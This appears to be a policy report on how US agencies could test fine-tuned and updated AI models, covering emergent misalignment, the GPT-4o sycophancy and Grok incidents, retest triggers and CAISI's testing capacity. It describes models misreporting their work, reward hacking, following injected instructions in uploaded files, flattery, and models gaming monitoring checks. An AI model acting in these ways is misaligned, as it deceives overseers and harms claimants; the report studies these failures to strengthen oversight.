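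Other remedies leave more of the misbehaviour in place. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answers, cut the Llama model's misaligned rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. It cut the rate on GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three countermeasures used in production made misbehaviour rarer, but it still appeared in response to particular triggers, some of them harmless prompts. A generic test could miss this remaining misbehaviour, so testers should include prompts that resemble the agency's training data,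 including its forms and reference numbers.

### How far this applies to ordinary agency data

The dramatic results come from training data that somebody made harmful on purpose, and no benefits office will train a model on 6,000 examples of sabotage. Betley and colleagues saw no such effect from secure code, which is the closest comparison to ordinary office material. It would be wrong to tell an agency that fine-tuning on its claim letters will probably produce a model that tries to harm people. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals applies much better to agencies, because much of the training data behind it was ordinary.

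But agency records are not always harmless. An archive may contain years of unlawful denials, or letters that misstated the appeal deadline. Chua and colleagues found in 2025 that training on bad medical and security advice caused stronger emergent misalignment than training on bad code. Their data was deliberately wrong. An archive that is mostly right should have a much weaker effect, but how much weaker is unknown.

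Training by reward may be more likely to cause trouble. Taylor and colleagues found that teaching a model to exploit loopholes in its scoring could cause emergent misalignment even without harmful content. An agency that rewarded its assistant for closing cases quickly could teach it to close cases it hadn't read. That would be harmful even if it didn't lead to other bad behavior.

### Four policies, one benefits office

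Suppose a benefits agency hires an integrator, which builds an assistant by fine-tuning a released model on 20,000 old claim letters. The assistant can open any claimant's file, draft a decision and queue it for a caseworker's approval. It might give a claimant the wrong deadline, follow instructions hidden in a medical report that a claimant uploads, or open a file for a snooping employee. It might also tell the caseworker that it checked the wage records when it had not.

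**Testing only the released model** would let one report serve every agency, which would avoid a lot of repeated testing. This is mostly enough for dangerous capabilities. CAISI often tests models with their safeguards reduced, so its score is already near the worst case for what fine-tuning could unlock, and training on claim letters would not teach a model chemistry. An agency that trained a model on attack techniques, or gave it hacking tools, would need a new capability test. But a capability report would not show any of the benefits office's four problems. A behaviour report would show whether the model often misreports its own work, but not whether the office's training had made that worse or how the model handles the office's files.

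**Testing every agency version** could catch all four problems. It would also put the same burden on a parks office whose chatbot answers questions about campground hours. Even a small office that only wrote a new system prompt would have to wait for a test, and it might well buy an untested consumer product instead or do without.

**One option is to test only high-risk versions.** OMB's memo M-25-21 already defines a category of high-impact AI, which would probably include the benefits office's assistant but not the campground chatbot. However, the category depends mainly on the decision a system informs, not on what the system can access. If the benefits office used its assistant only to summarise files, officials could argue that no decision depended on it, although it could still open every record. The agency also applies the label itself and has an obvious reason to avoid it. A contract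 condition could address the access problem by also covering any version that can open sensitive files, change records or move money.

**Testers could measure only the effects of the agency's changes** and rely on the existing report for the released model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) takes a similar approach in research, measuring how much a model shifts after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour. It pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It also records whether the model became less capable or less coherent, since a model that has got worse at its job can look misaligned.

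For the benefits office, the testers would build a copy of the agency's system with invented claimants, then run the released model and the fine-tuned one inside it on the same requests. Suppose they send 400 improper requests for a file to each, and the released model complies with 2% and the fine-tuned one with 8%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of requests to each model, the standard error of the difference is

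√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) ≈ 0.015,

so the increase is 6 percentage points, give or take 3. With 100 requests each, the same rates would give a range from about 0 to 12 points, and the testers could hardly say whether the training had done any harm. A few hundred trials per behaviour can therefore reveal a large change. They can't reveal a small change in a rare behaviour. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 1 failure in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials on each model.

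By running both models in the same copy of the system, the agency can also learn whom to ask for a fix. If both follow the instructions hidden in the medical report, the fault lies in the released model or in how the integrator connected it to the files. If only the fine-tuned model follows them, the fault lies in the fine-tuning.

The test report should give the rates for both the released and fine-tuned models, because the difference alone can mislead. If both misreport their work in 15% of cases, the difference is zero, but claimants still have a bad assistant. This policy also depends on a good baseline, and CAISI's testing so far provides one mainly for capabilities. Even so, the policy suits the benefits office better than the other three, as long as the agency uses it only for versions that pass the high-risk test. For small changes to low-risk assistants, the agency can rely on the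 released model's report.

### Who would run the tests

CAISI should not test each agency's assistant itself. It has the baseline and the methods, but it does not know disability law well enough to spot a wrong deadline. Its March agreement with GSA already points towards CAISI writing methods for agencies to use.

The agency knows the work, and the testing that M-25-21 already requires of it should catch the false deadline. But the memo does not specifically require agencies to check whether fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing. A short list of required comparisons in the contract would cover that gap without creating a second process, since the same staff could run them on the same copy of the system.

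The contractor is the only party sure to have both models and the setup that connects them to the files. But it has a financial interest in the outcome, so it should not be the only judge. The final GSA clause helps because, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains, it requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the model is configured. The contractor could run the standard comparisons, and agency staff could add their own cases and reread a sample of the transcripts.

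Privacy rules limit how far the contractor can test with real cases. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that GSA's June draft included "eyes off" handling of government data, meaning the contractor's staff should not read it. The final clause lets hosting and support firms see such data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Testing with invented claimants avoids this problem, but they are less realistic, and a model may detect that they are invented.

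### Who owns a customized model

Ownership affects who may hand a model to a tester. Under GSA's March draft, the government owned any model fine-tuned under the contract and the contractor kept only its base model, according to Jenner & Block. The June draft also gave the government full ownership of "custom developments". Vendors disliked how much that phrase covered, and speakers at GSA's July listening session called the definition too broad, Alston & Bird reported. The trade group ACT stressed in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that companies keep model weights they developed before the contract and independently of it. The final clause widened its protection for such material, but it still treats fine-tuned weights as held for the government by the contractor, who must delete them when the contract closes.

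The split in ownership is easier to see with a LoRA adapter. The government would own the adapter and the developer would own the base model, and neither could run the agency version without the other's part. The benefits agency could give CAISI its adapter, but CAISI would also need the base model to test it. CAISI may already have access to that model under its voluntary agreements with developers, but those concern national security and might not cover claim letters.

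The ownership terms could also block testing by accident. The March draft required contractors to treat custom developments as the government's confidential information and barred them from using these without the contracting officer's written permission. Under such terms, an integrator could not send the fine-tuned model to an outside evaluator, or even back to the developer, without that permission. A testing condition should grant it in advance.

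The final clause, as quoted by Zava, requires deletion of "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", including backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. If claimants sue two years later over wrongful denials, it may be impossible to rerun the model that drafted them. For high-risk versions, the agency should use the written exception to keep a sealed copy, along with the test records.

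### Where testing agency versions is a bad idea

The most practical objection is that there are too many versions to test. An agency may run dozens of assistants, and integrators change prompts constantly. Most of these changes add very little danger. For example, telling a model to sign its letters "Office of Claims" doesn't make it more likely to hack anything, and testing it again would take time that testers could spend on a payroll agent. Testing only high-risk versions answers most of this objection, provided that officials define "high-risk" sensibly.

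Contracts should not exempt a version from testing just because the agency did not fine-tune it and the weights are the same. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face intrusion suggest that the software and instructions around a model can matter as much as its training. An agency that replaces them with its own may lose some of the protection they provided.

Classified versions are the hardest case. They are the most likely to have fewer refusals and more dangerous tools, and outside testers may have no right to enter the rooms where these versions run. OMB's memo does not help, because it exempts national security systems. Some of CAISI's partners on the TRAINS Taskforce have staff with clearances, but a clearance alone does not entitle someone to see a particular intelligence programme.

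The difference test could partly solve the secrecy problem. CAISI could write the comparisons using unclassified material, and cleared agency staff could run them on both versions and report only the counts. The public might never see those counts, but the agency would know whether the model that refuses fewer requests about nerve agents had also become more willing to ignore a restriction. Some programmes will be too secret even for that, and for those the agency would have to rely on its own testing and the developer's.

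## Which updates should trigger a new test?

An update should trigger a full new test if it gives a model new abilities or permissions, or changes its results on a standing set of automated checks. Most other updates need only a record of the change. Testing after every change would delay urgent fixes, and a rule that relies on developers to report harmful changes would miss the ones they haven't noticed. In two incidents in 2025, a model's behaviour became much worse overnight, once through retraining and once through a few lines of instructions.

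### How a model changes after its test

A developer can retrain a model without changing its name. GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each involved new training, so a customer who chose GPT-4o in May 2024 was using a noticeably different model by the following spring.

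Other changes do not alter the model's weights. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, loosen or tighten the filters, or connect the model to a new tool such as a web browser. It can also let the model use more computing power on each answer, which usually makes it better at hard problems, including hacking. An integrator or agency can make most of these changes to its own version, and the developer may never hear about them.

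### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. The company's early conclusion was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed the problem.

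OpenAI did test the combined model. Its automated evaluations looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and released the update anyway. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version. The episode lasted about five days, so a two-week government test would have ended after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It has since said that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and that bad behaviour can now block a release.

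### Grok, July 2025

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that supplied instructions to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The change accidentally restored old instructions, according to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply "just like a human". Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it after 16 hours and then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible.

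Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to its system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If xAI's account is right, xAI could not have given advance notice of the change because it had not approved it.

A model's answers can also change without an update. Later that July, Willison quoted xAI's explanation of why Grok 4 was still giving odd answers. When asked its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinions, it searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said. xAI fixed both problems by editing the prompt. A test run before the meme spread could not have found the surname problem, and a rule that requires retesting only after an update would not have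 triggered a second test.

### What existing rules count as a change

The GSA clause requires a contractor to report, within seven calendar days, any "material change that materially increases" bias in the model's output. Will reports that the duty also covers changes that weaken the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrade its performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm it found, and the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change, according to Zava. OpenAI knew about the flattery by 27 April, so under this clause it could have waited until 4 May to tell an agency, about five days after it restored the old version.

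The duty also applies only to changes for the worse. A model that becomes much better at breaking into networks has not degraded, so the contractor would not have to report the change unless the guardrails had also weakened. The duty is narrower than a rule in the June draft, which would have required notice of routine model updates and changes of provider, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

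When a contractor replaces a model, the final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to give the government access to the old and new versions at the same time. The period is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days. An agency could use the overlap to test, but the clause does not require it to.

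The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9925, defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a report on the modified model, including the results of any risk assessments, by the time it deploys the model. If the deployment is confidential for national-security reasons, the developer could send the report to the Commerce Department and publish it later.

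None of the three examples involves retraining, but elsewhere the bill counts fine-tuning as a form of substantial modification, so the term's meaning is unsettled. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a new Commerce official would have to write the criteria within 180 days. The GPT-4o update and the Grok change would probably not qualify, because the bill focuses on mass casualties, billion-dollar losses and similar disasters. It would also require the largest developers' licensed outside verifiers to report at least every six months.

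Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give regulators a report explaining why a model's most serious risks are acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training, new tools or more computing per answer. If the change is deliberate, they should update the report before the change reaches customers. The most capable models generally need a new report every six months even without such a change. The code comes closest to covering the full range of updates, but developers still decide whether their own explanations have failed.

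The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their applications. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but changes outside the plan may need a new review. This works well for software that reads mammograms, because its job is narrow and testers can measure its accuracy. A general chatbot has no comparable single measure, though an assistant that drafts benefit decisions comes closer.

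### One model through a year

Most of these rules fit one of four designs. The government can retest a model on a calendar, when the developer gives notice, when a fixed set of automated checks shows a shift, or when the model's capabilities jump. In the benefits office example, CAISI fully tests the assistant's underlying model in December, and the office starts using it in January. The calendar design requires new tests at the end of June and December. The notice design uses the GSA clause's wording. The automated checks run daily and cover refusals, accuracy and false claims about the model's own work, but not hacking or browsing. The capability design requires a full test when the model's hacking score rises sharply.

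| Update during the year | Calendar | Developer's notice | Automated checks | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: the developer patches a hole in a filter | No extra test | None needed | No alarm | No test |
| March: retraining makes the model claim more often to have read files it never opened | Found in June | None until the developer notices | Alarm within a day or so | Missed |
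| May: a faulty system prompt runs for 16 hours | Missed | Arrives after the fix | Caught two times in three | Missed |
| June: the model gets a web browser | Tested in June | None needed | Missed | Missed |
| August: more computing per answer sharply improves its hacking | Found in December | None needed | Missed | Full test |
| October: the developer loosens a filter to reduce needless refusals | Found in December | Within seven days | Alarm | Missed |
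| November: a new major version replaces the model | Tested in December | Notice and about 30 days' access | Alarm if behaviour differs | Full test if the score jumps |

**Testing on a calendar** is the only design that does not depend on someone noticing a change, so it protects best against problems like Grok's surname. But the office would use the model for about three months before anyone found out that it was misreporting its work. A developer could also hold back a risky update until the testers had left, or give them an older version. Unannounced test dates would make this harder, as would recording a digital fingerprint of the weights and instructions so that the office could check that it uses the tested version.

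**Notice** costs the government almost nothing and can come with an explanation. Its weakness is that the developer decides what is material. Under the GSA clause, a developer that tests less also finds fewer problems to report. It would be better to base the duty on the type of change, because it is easy to establish that a developer gave the model a browser, but lawyers could argue for months over whether an update made the model less truthful. A contract could require notice before any retraining, new tool or large increase in computing per answer, whether or not the developer thinks the change is harmful.

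**Automated checks** are the fastest of the four. Suppose they run 400 trials of each of 20 behaviours every day, and the model that CAISI tested failed 2% of the time on each. If the alarm goes off at 20 failures in 400 (5%), there would be only one or two false alarms a year. A rise to 8% would set off the alarm on about 99 days in 100, but a rise to 3% would do so on only about one day in 50. A daily run has a two in three chance of falling within a 16-hour fault, compared with about one in ten for a weekly run.

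Testers should always compare each new version with the one that CAISI tested. If they compared it only with the previous version, the failure rate could rise by two points a month, from 2% to 26% in a year, and rarely cause alarm. Checks also cannot catch problems they do not measure, which is why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery. A developer could also train a model on the test questions, or treat the office's nightly batch differently from ordinary use.

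**A capability trigger** is the best way to catch the August change, which the GSA clause would let pass without notice. A natural threshold would be a rise of 120 points on CAISI's scoring scale, which roughly doubles a model's odds of success on a task. But a capability trigger would have missed both 2025 incidents, because neither model became dangerous by becoming more capable. Someone also has to run the hacking test to find out whether the score has risen that much. A developer could stay under the threshold by releasing an improvement in several small steps, or by adding new tools that leave the score of the model alone unchanged. A test can also become too easy to show a large improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra already has a perfect record against Zero Energy, so a stronger model could improve on it only by working faster or more cheaply.

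No single design would catch all seven updates in time. I'd combine automated checks with advance notice for certain types of change, and add regularly scheduled tests in case those miss something. In the example year, the retraining in March, the new browser in June, the extra computing in August and the new version in November would all require advance notice. The automated checks would catch the loosened filter and probably the faulty prompt. The office would not need a full government test each time. A new browser needs tests for hijacking and unauthorised actions on websites, while extra computing mainly needs a new capability test.

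### What retesting costs

Security fixes have to go out quickly. OpenAI took one business day to fix the holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A rule requiring a 30-day test before any change would have left them open for a month. The contract should let developers install security patches first and have them tested afterwards. It should also let them return to an already tested version without asking for approval. A strict rule requiring tests of changed instructions would have forbidden OpenAI's late-night prompt edit, which was untested.

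However, a developer could release a retrained model with a filter fix and call the whole release a security update. A plan like the FDA's would help prevent this. The developer and the agency could agree in advance that filter patches may go live at once if they leave the weights and tools unchanged and the results of automated checks stay within set limits. Anything else in the release would have to wait.

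Freezing a model avoids surprises but gives up improvements, including some in safety. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. An agency that froze the older version to keep its test report valid would be left with the worse model. It could not keep that version for long anyway, because developers retire old models. Zava reports that on 30 September, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 14 months after the date in the model's version number. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November too, so an agency that relied on them would also have to rebuild its checks.

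The automated checks would also become less useful as the questions became known. Keeping the questions secret slows this, but every run sends them to whoever hosts the model, which is often the developer. An office can mix them with ordinary work, write new ones regularly and use some only once or twice a year. But a 6% failure rate on this month's questions is hard to compare with 2% on last month's, so the testers need to put the new questions to both versions of the model, which requires access to the old one. The GSA clause's 15 or 30 days of overlap would allow this, but only when the developer is replacing a model. A contract should require the same access when a developer retrains a model without changing its name, as happened with GPT-4o.

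## How much testing capacity would each scope need?

CAISI probably has just enough people to test the leading American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, provided those people did nothing else. Adding behaviour tests would take about 18 full-time testers in all, and adding ten agency versions of every model would take more than 30. Each figure could easily be wrong by half. It is more certain that agency versions would take the most staff time, because each model release adds a new set to test, and that monthly checks would take the least.

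### CAISI's money and staff

Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI in 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The centre has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, because it also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising agencies' technology. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's continuing budget at $11 million.

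That document gives no separate headcount for CAISI. It lists 93 positions and $57 million for all of NIST's AI work, so if CAISI's share of the positions matches its share of the money, it has about 18. NIST's expansion plans give a similar estimate. NIST expects another $16 million to pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in 2027, and at that rate CAISI's $11 million pays for about 17. The real team may be a good deal larger, because these estimates leave out contractors and staff on loan from other agencies. They do include managers and support staff, who don't test models. Of the 34 posts that NIST wants to add, about 25 are for people who could plausibly test models, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence. If the present staff has the same mix, CAISI has about 13 testers of its own.

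The $16 million is the increase the president requested for 2027, and it would bring the centre's budget to $27 million. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing and $5 million on research and published evaluations. It aims to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 if it gets the increase, or four if it doesn't. CAISI does much of its testing without publishing, so these targets understate its output, but they don't suggest that it is ready to examine every major release.

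Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its 2027 bills in mid-November. Agencies generally stay at the previous year's level under a stopgap. The House's bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI could still get its increase out of that sum, but other NIST laboratories would have to take deeper cuts. NIST has already shed more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office, CyberScoop reports. Its Information Technology Laboratory, an obvious place to borrow computer scientists from, lost about 89 people in a year and has 289 left.

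Two proposals in the House would make CAISI's funding more secure. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials, and make it eligible for $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Some members wanted more, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million.

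The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have authorised $100 million a year through 2029. In July its sponsors instead introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which leaves out CAISI. Daniel King, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports that bill but still wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI.

### The British institute

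Britain's AISI has far more money than CAISI and more than three times the staff. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which gives a similar figure of just under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million.

Developers' own documents show the difference in output. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. AISI also had the resources to build the Zero Energy network. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, which may report its findings to developers privately, and whose work on ChatGPT Agent showed that it can find serious flaws too.

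AISI's $80 million also pays for research that no contract condition would need, so it is not the price of a testing requirement. Matching that funding would not guarantee that officials listened to the testers. Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved when officials decided in 2026 to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although its staff seem to have tested one of the models days earlier.

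### An estimate of the work

Most of the inputs to this estimate are assumptions. The number of developers is not, since CAISI has testing agreements with five. Suppose that each of them makes four major releases a year, that CAISI tests each release for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and that each of those three areas takes 40 staff-days, or four people for two weeks. The yearly total is

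5 × 4 × 3 × 40 = 2,400 staff-days.

A full-time tester works about 220 days a year, so this needs about 11 testers.

Behaviour tests get 80 staff-days per release, because testers must write many scenarios and read many transcripts. Each agency version gets 15 staff-days, enough to run the released and customised models side by side and examine the differences. A monthly check of each developer's current model gets 10, mostly for investigating alarms from automated tests.

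| Scope | Added staff-days | Total staff-days | Full-time testers | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities | 2,400 | 2,400 | 11 | $10 million |
| Behaviour as well | 1,600 | 4,000 | 18 | $16 million |
| Ten agency versions per release as well | 3,000 | 7,000 | 32 | $28 million |
| A monthly check on each developer as well | 600 | 7,600 | 35 | $30 million |

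The costs come from NIST's request for $16 million and 25 full-time employees, or about $640,000 per employee. Only about $200,000 of that is pay and benefits, and the rest goes to contracts, equipment and other expenses. About a quarter of the new posts are for managers, computer support and administration, so each tester costs about $870,000.

On these figures, CAISI's current $15 million would cover testing for dangerous capabilities with some money left over. The $20 million in the House Science Committee's bill would also cover testing behaviour, and the president's $27 million would nearly cover testing ten agency versions of each release. But CAISI also has to fund its other duties from the same budget.

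As a rough check, CAISI's 40-odd evaluations up to May 2026 come to fewer than 20 a year. The narrowest scope, with 20 releases a year tested in three areas, would need 60 tests. If NIST counts a model tested in all three areas as one evaluation, CAISI is already working at close to the pace required. If it counts each area separately, CAISI would have to triple its pace.

### What moves the estimate

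Doubling one assumption at a time, with everything in the last row of the estimate included, shows which ones matter.

| Assumption | Original | Doubled | Testers needed (from 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 69 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 4 | 8 | 66 |
| Agency versions per release | 10 | 20 | 48 |
| Staff-days per capability area | 40 | 80 | 45 |
| Staff-days on behaviour per release | 80 | 160 | 42 |
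| Staff-days per monthly check | 10 | 20 | 37 |

The number of releases matters so much because nearly all the work repeats with each one. Four a year is realistic for OpenAI, since CAISI or AISI tested its GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, but it is probably too high for some other developers. The number of developers depends on how the condition defines "developer." If it covered every firm that fine-tunes a free model for an agency, there could be dozens, so a spending threshold like the one in Carson's proposal would avoid a lot of testing.

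Ten agency versions per release is a guess, and probably a low one given how much AI the government buys. But few of those versions need their own test. If only three in ten can read or change sensitive records, and only those are tested, the total falls from 7,600 staff-days to 5,500, or 25 testers. If the agencies test those versions themselves, CAISI needs only 21 testers, but the agencies may have nobody to do the work, and the contract would have to fund them too.

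The estimate leaves out retesting after material changes and building new tests. If each developer made two changes a year that each called for a partial test of 60 staff-days, CAISI would need almost three more testers. If building something like Zero Energy takes four people five months, or about 370 staff-days, one new test a year in each of the three capability areas would take about 1,100 staff-days, or five testers. Building those tests would be nearly half as much work as running the narrowest scope, but skipping it would be a mistake because even a test as hard as Zero Energy can stop being useful after one round.

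Computing adds little to the cost of most capability tests. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that running a finished model is cheap compared with training one. A dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Behaviour tests that look for rare failures in long tasks are the exception because they need many runs.

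Secure computing is harder to get. Testing a model against secret material takes computers approved for classified work and staff with clearances. Khan argues that the arrangements for sharing such material with CAISI do not yet exist in usable form, though the TRAINS Taskforce is a start. Clearances also make staff less interchangeable. With 11 testers across three fields, each field has three or four people, and one resignation could remove a quarter of the government's capacity to test for chemical dangers.

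Khan considers the shortage of experts, not computers, the main constraint, even at $100 million a year. NIST plans to pay most of its new technical staff $143,913 or $169,279, and AI companies can offer far more. The House Science Committee's bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 people outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. This would help fill the most senior posts but cover fewer than half of the 35 testers in the widest scope. People who have worked at a frontier developer are the most useful recruits, and many will want to go back, so CAISI would need rules on who may test a former employer's model. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal for strengthening CAISI recommends bringing in industry researchers for short tours but includes no such rules.

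### When testers can't keep up

Having exactly enough testers for an average year would not be enough, because developers don't space out their releases. Suppose that 20 releases arrive at random over the year and that the whole team works on one at a time, for both capabilities and behaviour. Each release then needs 3 × 40 + 80 = 200 staff-days. With N testers, a test lasts S = 200/N working days and the team is busy for a share u = 20S/220 of the year. Queueing theory gives the average wait before a test starts as

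W = S × u / (2(1 − u)).

With 18 testers, u is slightly above 1, so the backlog grows indefinitely. With 20 testers, the average wait settles at about 50 working days. It falls to about 11 with 25 testers and five with 30. Real queues would be longer because a chemist can't help when three hacking tests arrive at once, and competing developers may release at similar times.

A 30-day early-access period, like the one in EO 14409, contains about 21 working days. With 25 testers, the average release would wait 11 days and spend eight in testing, which just fits. But many releases would miss the deadline, because some would wait much longer than average. A sensible plan would therefore leave about a quarter of the testers' time free. That would raise the number of testers needed for capabilities and behaviour from 18 to 24, and the cost from $16 million to $21 million. The widest scope would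 need 46 testers and cost about $40 million.

A team that has fallen behind will be tempted to do fewer test runs, because runs are the easiest thing to cut and an agency reading a one-page summary would not notice. In the benefits office's comparison of two models, cutting the number of requests to a quarter hid a large change. Every report should therefore state how many runs the testers did, so that officials can judge whether a clean record is the result of too little testing.

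Another solution is a deadline after which the developer may go ahead. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the centre has the staff for it. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies can reasonably want this protection from a slow or underfunded office, but Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was overloaded. An automatic pass would also benefit officials who wanted to neutralise the testing by underfunding the centre, and developers who all released at the same busy time of year.

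Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of an automatic pass. A contract condition could be gentler, because a late test delays a government purchase, not the public release. While the test is pending, an agency could keep using an older version that has already been tested. After one extension, it could buy the new model provisionally for low-risk work, with no access to sensitive files and no power to change records. That way, the developer could still make some sales when CAISI is busy, without the benefits office giving an untested model access to its claims database.

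### Where to find more testers

The government already employs many of the people it needs. The national laboratories have weapons scientists, secure buildings and large computers, and the NSA has hackers. If CAISI borrowed the weapons scientists, it wouldn't have to train its own nuclear specialists. But these agencies also use AI. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models, and the Department of Energy has computing agreements with AI companies, so a laboratory could have to judge a supplier it depends on. The NSA might want the best hacking model for itself, and might prefer not to disclose a flaw it could exploit. CAISI has a milder conflict of interest because it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists mainly to promote economic growth.

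Federally funded research centres are independent organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes four of them as assessors under EO 14409: a security centre at MITRE, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Under the proposal, the NSA's director would no longer both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The paper notes that an extra assessor adds time and cost.

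The centres' conflict of interest comes more from their sponsors than from developers. If the Pentagon badly wants a model, a centre that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to call it unsafe. To avoid this, a centre could test models for agencies other than its sponsor. Some researchers also have ties to developers. Carnegie Mellon, for instance, has worked with Anthropic on a study of cheating models. Disclosure and recusal should be enough there.

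The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors. King explains that a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation of its choice. Every six months, the organisation would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. Developers with at least $1 billion in development spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only a lighter audit of whether they follow their own published plans. The licensed organisations would examine a whole company rather than test one model for an agency, but they could probably do both.

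Developers would pick and pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. King thinks competition would reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent auditor and the Commerce Department could revoke an auditor's licence. But developers may prefer auditors who are lenient as well as fast and competent. Testing firms can also have other products to sell. Scale AI, for example, made both the DualChem benchmark and Defense Llama. CAISI could reduce these problems by assigning auditors itself, rotating them between developers and paying them from a common fund to which all developers contribute.

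Khan doubts that private assessors are necessary. Governments usually license them when there are too many products for officials to examine, as with cloud services, where accredited firms do the assessments. Five developers are few enough for officials to handle, and government testers could start sooner than a new industry could. This argument is convincing for released models but weaker for agency versions, which could number in the hundreds. Licensed assessors would be most useful for those versions.

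Developers could also run the tests themselves, with the government repeating a sample. They have the staff, the models and the computers, and they already do much of this work. If CAISI reran a fifth of the behaviour tests, its share of that work would fall from 1,600 staff-days to 320, and it could cover capabilities and behaviour with about 12 testers instead of 18. Random checks are quite good at catching false results. If a developer misreported m results and the government reran a random share f of all the tests, the chance of catching at least one would be

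1 − (1 − f)^m.

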